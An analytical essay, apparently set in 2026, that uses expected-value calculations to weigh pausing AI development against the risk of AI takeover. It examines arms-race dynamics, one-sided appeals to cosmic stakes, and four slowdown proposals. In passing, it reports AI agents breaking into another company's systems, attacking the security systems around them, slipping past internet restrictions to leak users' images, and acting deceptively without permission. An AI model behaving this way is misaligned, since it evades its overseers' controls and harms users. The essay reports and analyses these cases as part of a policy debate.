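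Racing is hard to justify if, as Greenblatt estimates, a two-year pause would remove 10 to 15 percentage points of AI takeover risk. If a takeover would lose the whole future, and a future controlled by the rival would be 20 percent worse than one controlled by the better side, skipping the pause would have to raise the better side's chance of winning by 50 to 75 points. If Barnett is right that a pause would remove very little risk, say 0.1 points, an increase of half a point would be enough.

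### When both sides run the same sum

Both sides can do this calculation correctly and still end up worse off. Suppose each of two countries values a universe it controls at 100 and one its rival controls at 80. If neither races, each has an even chance of winning, and the existential risk is 10 percent. A country that races alone raises its chance of winning to 80 percent and the risk to 15 percent. If both race, their chances are even again, but the risk is 20 percent.

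| | Existential risk | Expected value to country A | Expected value to country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 10% | 81 | 81 |
| Only A races | 15% | 81.6 | 71.4 |
| Only B races | 15% | 71.4 | 81.6 |
| Both race | 20% | 72 | 72 |

Whatever B does, A does slightly better by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and each gets 72, when each could have had 81 if neither had raced. One of them may have better values, but the race makes it no more likely to win.

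If racing added 7 points of risk each time instead of 5, each country would do better to hold back even if the other raced. Convincing rivals that AI is dangerous could therefore slow a race without a treaty.

The founding of AI companies has followed a similar pattern. Altman proposed what became OpenAI so that someone other than Google would build advanced AI first. Musk later left OpenAI and started another competitor. Starting new companies to prevent one developer from dominating made a single winner less likely, but it gave each developer more rivals to worry about.

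### If one side stops alone

People who favor racing can reply that if their side stops, the other side will win. In the table, a country that holds back while its rival races gets 71.4, slightly less than it would get by racing too.

The case for racing is stronger if the rival is more careless. Suppose an AI built by the careful side has a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and one built by the careless side has a 30 percent chance. If each side is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is 20 percent. If racing raises the careful side's chance of finishing first to 80 percent, the overall risk falls to 14 percent, even if both sides have equally good values. But if hurrying also raises the risk from the careful side's AI to 20 percent, the overall risk is 22 percent, which is higher than without racing.

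Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to buy time for safety avoids this problem if the leader does slow down. A developer could also promise to help a careful rival. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing and start assisting if another safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building AGI first. According to *Not for Private Gain*, when OpenAI proposed its restructuring, it didn't say publicly whether the new company would keep this promise. A developer that made such a promise would presumably also decide for itself whether a rival qualified.

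### Agreeing to share

Instead of racing or stopping alone, countries could agree to hold back together. If both countries in the example could check that the other was holding back, each would get 81 instead of 72. Several proposals from 2026 rely on agreements of this kind.

They could also agree in advance to divide everything beyond the Earth equally. Each would value one half of the universe at 100 per unit and the other half at 80, for an average of 90. An even chance of winning everything is worth the same to them, but with the split, neither would gain territory by finishing first. People who mainly want security and a good life for their own descendants should like this deal even more, since half the universe is far more than they need.

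The members of a winning alliance also have a selfish reason to share. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them band together and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might prefer a rule that nobody outgrows the rest. Davidson doubts this risk would deter an alliance with a strong common ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent a split.

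The winner may break a promise to share once nobody can enforce it. Davidson suggests that AI could help countries make commitments that others can trust, but such a commitment would need to be in place before one side pulled far ahead. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower can try to hold the leader back once the leader is five times as rich, for example by restricting its access to advanced chips. The strongest restrictions prevented 93 percent of the hundredfold gaps that would otherwise have developed in simulations where AI progress didn't speed up further AI progress, but only 12 percent in those where it did.

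## How to spot a one-sided appeal to cosmic stakes

The same large numbers can make either side of the AI debate look obviously right. Someone who counts 10^40 future lives when adding up the harm of a pause, but only the eight billion people alive today when adding up the harm of a catastrophe, will always favor speed. Someone who does the reverse will always favor delay. Three questions usually expose the trick:

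- Does the comparison cover the same length of time for the benefits of AI as for its risks?
- Does it include the same people on both sides?
- Does the person making it ask for equally good evidence of both?

A lopsided argument can still have a true conclusion, so it's worth redoing the comparison before rejecting it.

### A trillion dollars of progress

In June 2026, a post applied an economist's estimate of the value of faster progress to AI pauses. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours Podcast, objected to counting benefits over millions of years but not costs. The original estimate is simple enough to show how much that omission matters.

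In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, the economist Matt Clancy supposes that US income per person grows by 2.1 percent for one year instead of the usual 2 percent. Average income is about $90,000, so each American gains $90 a year. Over the 25 years until the average American retires, that comes to $765 billion for 340 million people. He also assumes that life expectancy rises 5 percent faster that year, which adds 1.8 days per person. At $282,000 per year of life, the low end of a US government range, those days are worth $479 billion. The total is about $1.2 trillion, and a more detailed model that includes discounting and future people gives the same answer.

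Clancy's figure is the value of a twentieth of a year's progress, not the cost of any particular pause, and he wasn't writing about AI. On the same assumptions, a pause that set the United States back a full year of progress would cost about $25 trillion.

A fair comparison values a catastrophe in the same way. The average American has about 40 years left to live, so at $282,000 per year of life, the lives of all 340 million Americans are worth about $3,800 trillion. A 0.03-percentage-point cut in the risk that everyone dies would then make up for losing a twentieth of a year's progress, and a 0.65-point cut would make up for losing the whole year.

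The table shows how the $1.2 trillion example changes with the time horizon. The million-year figures assume that 340 million Americans always earn $90,000 each, that the extra 0.1 percent lasts, and that nobody discounts future money.

| Period counted for the gain | Period counted for extinction | Gain | Loss from extinction | Risk that cancels the gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
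| Present lifetimes | Present lifetimes | $1.2 trillion | $3,800 trillion | 0.03 |
| A million years | Present lifetimes | $31,000 trillion | $3,800 trillion | Over 100 |
| A million years | A million years | $31,000 trillion | $31 million trillion | 0.1 |
| Present lifetimes | A million years | $1.2 trillion | $31 million trillion | 0.000004 |

Wiblin's objection applies to the second row, which implies that Americans should accept certain death in return for an extra $90 a year, even though they would not be alive to spend it. The last row contains the opposite mistake. The two fair comparisons give answers within a factor of about three of each other, while the two unfair ones differ by a factor of about 200 million.

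Even the third row uses assumptions that favor speed. Clancy compares the economy to a runner who sprints briefly and then stays ahead, but the lead is only about 18 days of ordinary progress. If technology eventually reaches a limit, the slower economy catches up. If that happened after 1,000 years, a risk of 0.0001 points, rather than 0.1, would be enough to cancel the gain.

Barnett, who replied to Wiblin, judges both the benefits and the risks of AI by their short-term effects because he doubts that anyone can predict the long-term ones. His argument therefore belongs in the first row, where the comparison is fair.

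### Half of Bostrom's argument

An accelerationist can quote Bostrom's 2003 paper accurately and still mislead people by citing the 10^29 potential lives lost with each second of delay but leaving out his conclusion that safety matters more than speed. Compared with the eight billion people an AI catastrophe might kill, that number makes a one-second pause look far worse than extinction.

A quick way to catch this mistake is to imagine that the risk of extinction is 100 percent. If the reasoning still favors going ahead, it must have left something out, in this case the future people who would also never live if humanity died. An accelerationist who expects AI to settle the stars without us could deny that extinction loses those lives, but would have to defend that claim separately.

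An advocate can also change the time horizon without mentioning it. Sam Altman once tweeted that without AI, humanity would just be waiting for an asteroid to blow it up. That may be true over millions of years, but nobody is choosing between building AI now and waiting that long. Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural disasters together at about one in a million per year, so a ten-year pause would add about 0.001 percentage points of natural risk. Asteroids are therefore a very weak reason to build advanced technology this decade, though they are a good reason to build it eventually.

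### Deaths during a delay

Safety advocates make the opposite omission when they count the cosmic future that could be lost but not the people who would die during a pause. One LessWrong reader defended Bostrom's 2026 paper by saying it broke a taboo on that site, and pointed out that the billions of people a pause might harm include the site's users and their parents.

Not everyone ignores these deaths. Greenblatt's break-even rates include them, and on the impersonal view they can count in full and still barely affect the answer. But a safety advocate who warns you that AI may kill your children is asking you to think about people alive today, so your aging parents belong in the same calculation. The advocate can't dismiss them by bringing up 10^40 future lives.

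Advocates of speed also leave out a benefit of delay. J Bostock, a commenter under Grace's essay, pointed out that if AI is going to kill everyone in ten years, a five-year pause gives everyone five more years of life, even if it makes AI no safer. Barnett replied that AI, unlike an asteroid, could also save lives, so postponing it does harm as well.

One calculation can include both the years of life gained and the years lost by delaying AI. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and a 90 percent chance of curing disease and aging. A year's delay gives eight billion people a 10 percent chance of an extra year, or 800 million expected years of life. But 60 million people die during that year, and each loses a 90 percent chance of being cured. If the cure would have given each of them 30 more years, the expected loss is about 1.6 billion years, and subtracting the gain leaves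 a net loss of about half that. If it would have given each of them 1,400 more years, as in Bostrom's example, the expected loss is over 90 times the gain, and only a safer AI could justify the delay.

### Evidence for benefits and for risks

Verdon has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at "zero or near zero", according to Truthdig, and he calls the stories about it fictitious. He also thinks stopping AI would sacrifice gains too large to estimate. If a forecast of catastrophe is worthless because no such thing has ever happened, then so are his hopes for space, because no AI has settled a galaxy either.

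A subtler version of this mistake is to predict the benefits from history but demand direct proof of the dangers. Someone might argue that technology has generally made people healthier and richer, so AI will too, and that anyone who disagrees should produce an experiment showing that it will kill us. The record of technology is real evidence, but history also includes what happened to colonized peoples and to most large animals when they met groups with more powerful technology. That history is at least as relevant if AI becomes much more capable than humans. And if only direct evidence counts, neither the benefits nor the dangers have been shown, since no AI has yet cured aging or conquered the world.

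Barnett points out a similar inconsistency among safety advocates. Nearly every account of how AI could cause extinction assumes that it would be extraordinarily capable. Yudkowsky, for example, imagines an AI quickly inventing molecular machines at least as sophisticated as living cells. Barnett replies that such an AI could use the same technology to cure aging or make billions of people rich. Someone who expects AI to be this powerful can't assume that its medical benefits would be small.

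An AI that can develop both a treatment for aging and a weapon isn't equally likely to develop each. The likelihood depends on its goals, and destroying things is usually easier than building them. A treatment for aging is harder to develop than a weapon because it has to work safely in billions of different bodies.

Barnett has also explained why inventing a cure would not be enough. More medical research in 1925 wouldn't have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners depended on industries that didn't exist yet, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects AI to speed up medicine mainly by doing many kinds of work across the economy. That takes time, so the first people saved might be those who fall ill years after the AI arrives. An AI takeover that required factories and robots would face similar delays. A forecaster who predicts that AI will have a robot army within a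 year but take thirty years to produce a cancer drug, or the reverse, needs a reason for the difference.

### Whether the two sides want the same thing

Grace's essay suggests that better evidence could settle most of the dispute. When she was about twelve, she and her younger brother fought in the car over his seatbelt, which he kept taking off and she kept putting back on. She happened to be winning when a van hit them. Losing the fight kept him in his seat, and he grew up healthy. Grace thinks the AI debate is mostly like this, because nearly everyone wants to stay alive and have a good future. If AI is dangerous, the accelerationists will also suffer if they win, and if it isn't, the people who worry about it will also lose out if they stop it.

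Several readers replied that people's values differ too. Adam Kaufman pointed out that some people would happily accept a 50 percent chance of death for a 50 percent chance of a superintelligence that shares our goals, while others would refuse a 10 percent chance of extinction for a 90 percent chance of utopia. The two groups could agree on every probability and still choose differently. Barnett said much depends on how bad you think it is to let aging parents die when faster medicine could have saved them. Another commenter doubted that accelerationists would accept Grace's talk of AI ending humanity, since many of them see AI as humanity's continuation, or what the roboticist Hans Moravec called "mind children".

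David Patterson's example shows why estimates of average lifespan may not persuade people. He imagines injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with a drug that has a 10 percent chance of killing her and a 50 percent chance of letting her live to 200. The girl's life expectancy would go up a lot, but her mother would be horrified. Accelerationists upset Patterson for the same reason.

Grace is right that facts matter a lot. Barnett puts the chance that AI directly causes extinction within 30 years at about 4 percent, while another commenter thinks humans would lose control of a superintelligence more than 90 percent of the time. People who disagree that much would probably disagree about a pause even if they had identical values. But no amount of evidence would settle the whole dispute. One way to find out how much would remain is to ask each side what result would change its mind. Barnett,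 for example, would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. Anyone who would race at any level of danger, or refuse AI however safe it became, disagrees about values rather than facts.

### Billion-year predictions

Barnett also rejects appeals to cosmic stakes altogether. He argues that no government would be justified in starting a catastrophic war because somebody calculated that it would benefit people over the next billion years. We would doubt the calculation, however much we cared about those people. He thinks we should be equally suspicious when someone wants to delay AI, and let people die as a result, for the sake of the distant future.

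The best reply is that extinction happens at a particular time, and it doesn't take much forecasting to know that it lasts. The last passenger pigeon died in 1914, and nobody needs a model of the next million years to predict that the species will still be extinct at the end of them. Likewise, the difficult predictions about AI are whether it will kill everyone and whether a pause would make that less likely, and both are fairly short-term. The war in Barnett's example is different because its supposed benefits depend on a billion years of politics going as planned.

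This doesn't answer everything Barnett says. He doubts the short-term prediction that a pause would make AI safer, and he thinks AI might fill the universe with worthwhile lives after we were gone. His objection works better against a pause meant to improve humanity's values than against one meant to keep people alive. But his objection also rules out lost galaxies as a reason to hurry.

There are also time horizons between present lifetimes and the death of the stars. In the discussion under Grace's essay, Greenblatt said that when he talks about people caring whether humanity has a future, he means several generations of children growing up and living normal lives. If we count only the next 1,000 years, with eight billion people alive at a time and lives of 80 years, there would be 100 billion lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then save an expected one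 billion. About 60 million people die each year, so even if AI could have prevented all of those deaths, the lives saved would offset about 17 years of them. If we counted only people alive today, the same cut in risk would offset just 16 months of deaths. Caring about our descendants can therefore change the answer without any prediction about other galaxies.

### A family dispute

Émile Torres, the philosopher who wrote the Truthdig essay, thinks both camps are asking the wrong question. Torres would put effective accelerationism and effective altruism about an inch apart on a map of ideologies five feet wide, with research on the harms AI already causes about three feet away. *ai as a psychosocial singularity*, a post on the EA Forum, similarly calls the two camps "different denominations of the same religion".

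Torres has good evidence for the resemblance. Verdon wants civilization to climb the Kardashev scale, and an appendix to Ord's *The Precipice* extends the scale to a civilization using all the energy in the universe. MacAskill worries that technological stagnation could lead to extinction or permanent collapse, and Verdon calls stagnation more dangerous than growth. Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known supporters of a ban, founded an institute whose original mission was to accelerate AI. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, has said he basically agrees with e/acc about everything except building human-level AI. Torres calls the argument a "family dispute" and considers both camps dangerous.

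The resemblance doesn't show that either camp is wrong about AI. Two doctors can want the same thing for a patient and disagree about whether an operation would kill her, and it matters to her which of them is right. People can also fear an AI takeover, or want better medicine for their parents, without wanting to settle space. But Torres is right that the shared vision makes some things easy to overlook. A calculation that includes only extinction and galaxies leaves out exploited workers, biased algorithms, disinformation and pollution. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, a pause that reduced these harms would have an extra benefit, and one that protected the companies causing them would have an extra drawback.

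### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Even someone who accepts the cosmic numbers may not want to accept every conclusion they imply. If the future could hold 10^40 lives, raising the chance of reaching it by one in 10^30 is worth ten billion expected lives, more than the number of people now on Earth. Anyone with a far-fetched story about saving the future could then demand that we ignore every ordinary problem. In a related puzzle that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying, but whatever chance you give him, he can promise a reward big enough to make handing it over look like a good bet.

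Tiny chances of enormous outcomes are a serious problem for simple expected-value reasoning, but most of the AI debate doesn't depend on them. Barnett's 4 percent chance of extinction is far higher than the risks people routinely insure against. Greenblatt thinks his pause would remove at least 10 percentage points of takeover risk. If they are even roughly right, AI is a large danger by ordinary standards and would deserve attention even if humanity could never expand into space.

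Suppose you ignore any chance below one in a million. You would still count the cosmic loss from delay, because that loss is a tiny share of the future, not a tiny chance of losing all of it. If a pause would reduce existential risk by less than one in a million, you would ignore that benefit and favor speed. But you would have to count a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which is a thousand times your limit. You would also have to apply the same limit to the chance that a pause never ends.

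You could instead decide that each extra galaxy matters less once civilization already has many. Speed then becomes less important, because the few galaxies lost by starting a year late would add little to the billions civilization would still have, but extinction would still mean losing all of them.

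## Four proposals to slow AI, worked through with numbers

OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August 2026. Dario Amodei wants an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable, the AI Futures Project wants ten more years before superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date. From the length of each delay, we can calculate the number of deaths and the share of the cosmic future lost, and then how much the delay would have to reduce risk to make up for each loss.

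The table assumes that c is 1 in 10 billion and that delaying AI delays expansion into space by the same amount of time. It uses Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day and a population of eight billion, so one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths among people alive today. The last row assumes a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Risk cuts are in percentage points.

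| | OpenAI's pause | Amodei's extra time | AI Futures Project's delay | Treaty with no end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 weeks | 2 years | 10 years | Unlimited |
| Share of the cosmic future lost | 1 in 260 billion | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 billion a year, plus the chance that it never ends |
| Deaths during the delay, at most | 2.4 million | 124 million | 620 million | 62 million a year |
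| Risk cut that repays the cosmic loss | 0.0000000004 | 0.00000002 | 0.0000001 | 0.00000001 a year, plus the chance that it never ends |
| Risk cut that repays the deaths, if only people now alive count | 0.03 | 1.55 | 7.8 | About 0.8 a year |
| Risk cut that repays the background hazard | 0.004 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 a year |

The death figures are upper limits. They assume that, from the day it arrived, AI would have prevented every death in the world, including those from car crashes and wars. Even Barnett expects AI's medical benefits to take time.

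Ord's larger value for c, 1 in 5 billion, would double the cosmic losses from delay and change none of the verdicts below.

### OpenAI's two weeks

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the pause. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. It stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the models it meant to release, and used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that OpenAI's largest planned training run restarted on August 28. Neither document mentions the far future.

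If the pause delayed advanced AI by the full two weeks, it would have to cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. A fall from 4 percent to 3.97 percent would be enough.

The real delay was probably shorter, because the pause covered one kind of training at one company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that it didn't need to slow down. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has modeled a different pause, a six-week delay to pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) while other research continues. His *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) says this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. If OpenAI's pause had the same proportional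 effect, it delayed AI by a day at most. That delay would account for at most 170,000 deaths, which a cut of 0.002 points would offset.

It's hard to tell whether the pause removed even that much risk. In one test, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and measured how often they tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI attributes Astra's better behavior to several long-running projects, so two weeks of extra work can't explain much of the improvement.

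Later events also suggest the fixes were incomplete. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, says OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after a series of security incidents. In one, an agent found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions, used a public chatbot and leaked users' images. OpenAI then canceled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and would go ahead with tasks without asking permission.

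Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes. With a full two-week delay, cutting risk by 0.04 percentage points would make the pause worthwhile for people now alive, but cutting it by 0.02 points wouldn't. On the impersonal view, 0.02 points would be more than enough, since the cut only has to exceed 0.004 points to offset the background hazard.

In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and raising the limit as confidence in safety grew. According to 凤凰网, they argued that people might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned. They didn't say who would enforce the limit or how long it might last. A limit that depends on confidence could delay the most powerful AI for a month or for centuries, so the table can't show how much would be lost.

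### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hopes that slower progress would give researchers "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable. He doesn't ask for a pause of fixed length, and he says that pacing AI doesn't mean halting training. He thinks the six-month pause that others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, by contrast, cheat, deceive and hack.

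Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives near-term reasons for acting now. AI has begun to speed up AI research, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet. He also feels the harm of waiting, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His phrase "grim cosmic dice" is only a figure of speech for a view he rejects, that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster which nobody can change.

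Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, and that a two-year delay would halve it. The delay would save an expected 160 million people alive now. That is slightly more than the number who would die during the delay, which is at most 124 million, or about 1.5 percent of people alive. If the delay removed only a tenth of the risk, it would save an expected 32 million lives, and people now alive would be worse off by up to 92 million deaths. On the impersonal view, though, a cut of 0.4 percentage points is still 20 million times the cut needed to offset the lost stars, and twice the cut needed to offset the background hazard.

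To see which input matters most, start with the case where the delay halves a 4 percent risk and change one number at a time. For people now alive, the delay stops being worthwhile if any one of these is true:

- It removes less than 39 percent of the risk.
- The risk was below 3.1 percent to begin with.
- It has to last more than about two years and seven months to achieve the same result.

If AI would have prevented only half of the deaths, the delay would need to remove just a fifth of the risk. The share of the risk removed is the likeliest of these inputs to flip the verdict, because people disagree about it so much. Greenblatt's estimate of a third to a half for a well-timed pause falls on both sides of the 39 percent line, and Barnett thinks the share would be tiny. (Greenblatt's own starting risk is much higher than 4 percent, so he would favor the delay even at a third.)

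On the impersonal view, the delay is still worthwhile if it removes more than a twentieth of the risk. If it halves the risk, the background hazard would have to exceed 1 percent a year to change this conclusion, and c would have to be about 100 million times larger.

The measures Amodei has proposed so far would delay AI by far less than two years. In his second essay, he suggests a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Lifland projects that this would delay an AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A five-month delay would mean at most 26 million extra deaths, which would be offset if it reduced extinction risk by about 0.3 percentage points.

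Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, which Lifland expects to add about four weeks if the company keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Moving staff to security work during that time helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That is a lot of useful work for a delay of two or three days in Lifland's model, and it supports Amodei's view that a company can slow down a little and get a lot safer. However, the number of issues fixed doesn't measure how much the risk of catastrophe fell.

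People who fear AI more find the offer much too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. He had read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 is more accurate. Häggström himself wants to stop the car. Lifland doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. If he is right, a two-year delay might remove well under 39 percent of the risk, and a longer one would be needed.

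Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. His answer would show how much of his position depends on the race with authoritarian states, because a pause that included China would remove the first reason and leave the other two.

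The political reactions have also been about the race, and none objected that a slower pace would waste the stars' resources. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all backed the first essay, and that Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes Amodei's condition that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly.

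### The AI Futures Project's ten years

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this scenario Plan A and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look*, the two countries would agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries progress slowly and publish nearly everything except their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, told Axios that the delay would give society more time to prepare. He and his colleagues want to use that time to solve problems that include losing control of AI, mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few companies or countries.

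None of this depends on cosmic stakes, although the scenario's epilogue imagines dividing up space by giving each person a ticket to roughly a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. If c is 1 in 10 billion, humanity would lose about ten people's tickets by delaying the full ten years.

The loss to people alive today is much larger, and whether the delay is worthwhile for them depends on the starting risk of extinction. The delay could lead to up to 620 million deaths, and to make up for that many it would have to cut the risk by 7.8 percentage points. If the risk is 4 percent, the delay can't do that even if it makes AI completely safe. If the delay halves the risk, it is worthwhile once the starting risk exceeds about 15.5 percent. The AI Futures Project's worked example, which Gan uses, gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If catastrophe meant everyone's death, the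 delay would need to remove only a little more than a tenth of that risk.

But 620 million is probably much too high, since AI would still be useful under Plan A. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still grow extremely fast during the slowdown, and only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. If AI can do nearly everyone's job, it can probably do a lot of medical research. If the AI available during the slowdown prevented half of the deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, the delay would need to cut the risk by 3.9 percentage points. If only people now alive count, someone who puts the risk at 4 percent should still oppose the plan, but someone who puts it at 20 percent should support it if it removes more than a fifth of that risk.

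On the impersonal view, the result is sensitive to the background hazard. At 0.1 percent a year, the hazard adds one percentage point of risk over the decade, so a delay that halved a 4 percent risk would still yield a net gain of one point. At 0.2 percent a year, the gain disappears. A 1 percent chance that the slowdown never ended would also reduce the gain by a point.

All of this assumes the deal holds for ten years. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing anyway, he would have American developers resume, as slowly as they could without losing. He estimates that the American lead is far shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary, so even he doesn't think one country could safely carry out the delay in the table's ten-year column without a deal.

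### The treaty with no end date

As Bostrom describes it, the treaty would ban advanced AI worldwide indefinitely, but he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares want people to build superintelligence eventually. He reports that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the planet through the transition. Neither their case, as he presents it, nor his reply depends on the number of stars.

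A treaty that lasted a century would lose only 1 part in 100 million of the cosmic future, so the delay matters much less than the chance that the treaty never ends.

Suppose that without the treaty, AI has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that the treaty would give researchers enough time to cut this to 5 percent. If the treaty is certain to end, it raises the chance of a good future from 80 to 95 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance that the treaty is permanent, the chance of a good future is 95 × 0.9, or 85.5 percent, and if there is a 20 percent chance, it is 76 percent. The treaty is therefore better than no treaty only if the chance that it is permanent is below about 16 percent.

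The more dangerous someone thinks AI is, the greater the chance they should accept that the treaty becomes permanent. If the treaty would cut the risk from 4 percent to 1 percent, it is worthwhile only if that chance is below 3 percent. If it would cut the risk from 95 percent to 5 percent, even a 90 percent chance would be acceptable. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore accept most of what Barnett says about permanent bans and still want a ban.

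The background hazard makes a long treaty harder to defend. In the example where the risk falls from 20 to 5 percent, a hazard of 0.1 percent a year over a century lowers the highest acceptable chance that the treaty becomes permanent from 16 percent to about 7 percent. A treaty that lasted more than about 170 years would do more harm than good even if it were certain to end. A sunset clause could make the treaty shorter and less likely to become permanent, provided governments were willing to let it lapse once researchers knew how to build safe AI.

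After a little over five years of delay, deaths among people now alive could outweigh the benefit to them of completely removing a 4 percent risk. If the treaty outlasted everyone alive today, it would be the same for them as never building superintelligence. In Bostrom's simplest model, that would be better for them only if the risk exceeded about 97 percent. At a 95 percent risk, launching would give them an average of 70 more years, compared with 40 without it. At 99 percent, launching would give them only 14. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore favor the treaty even if future generations counted for nothing.
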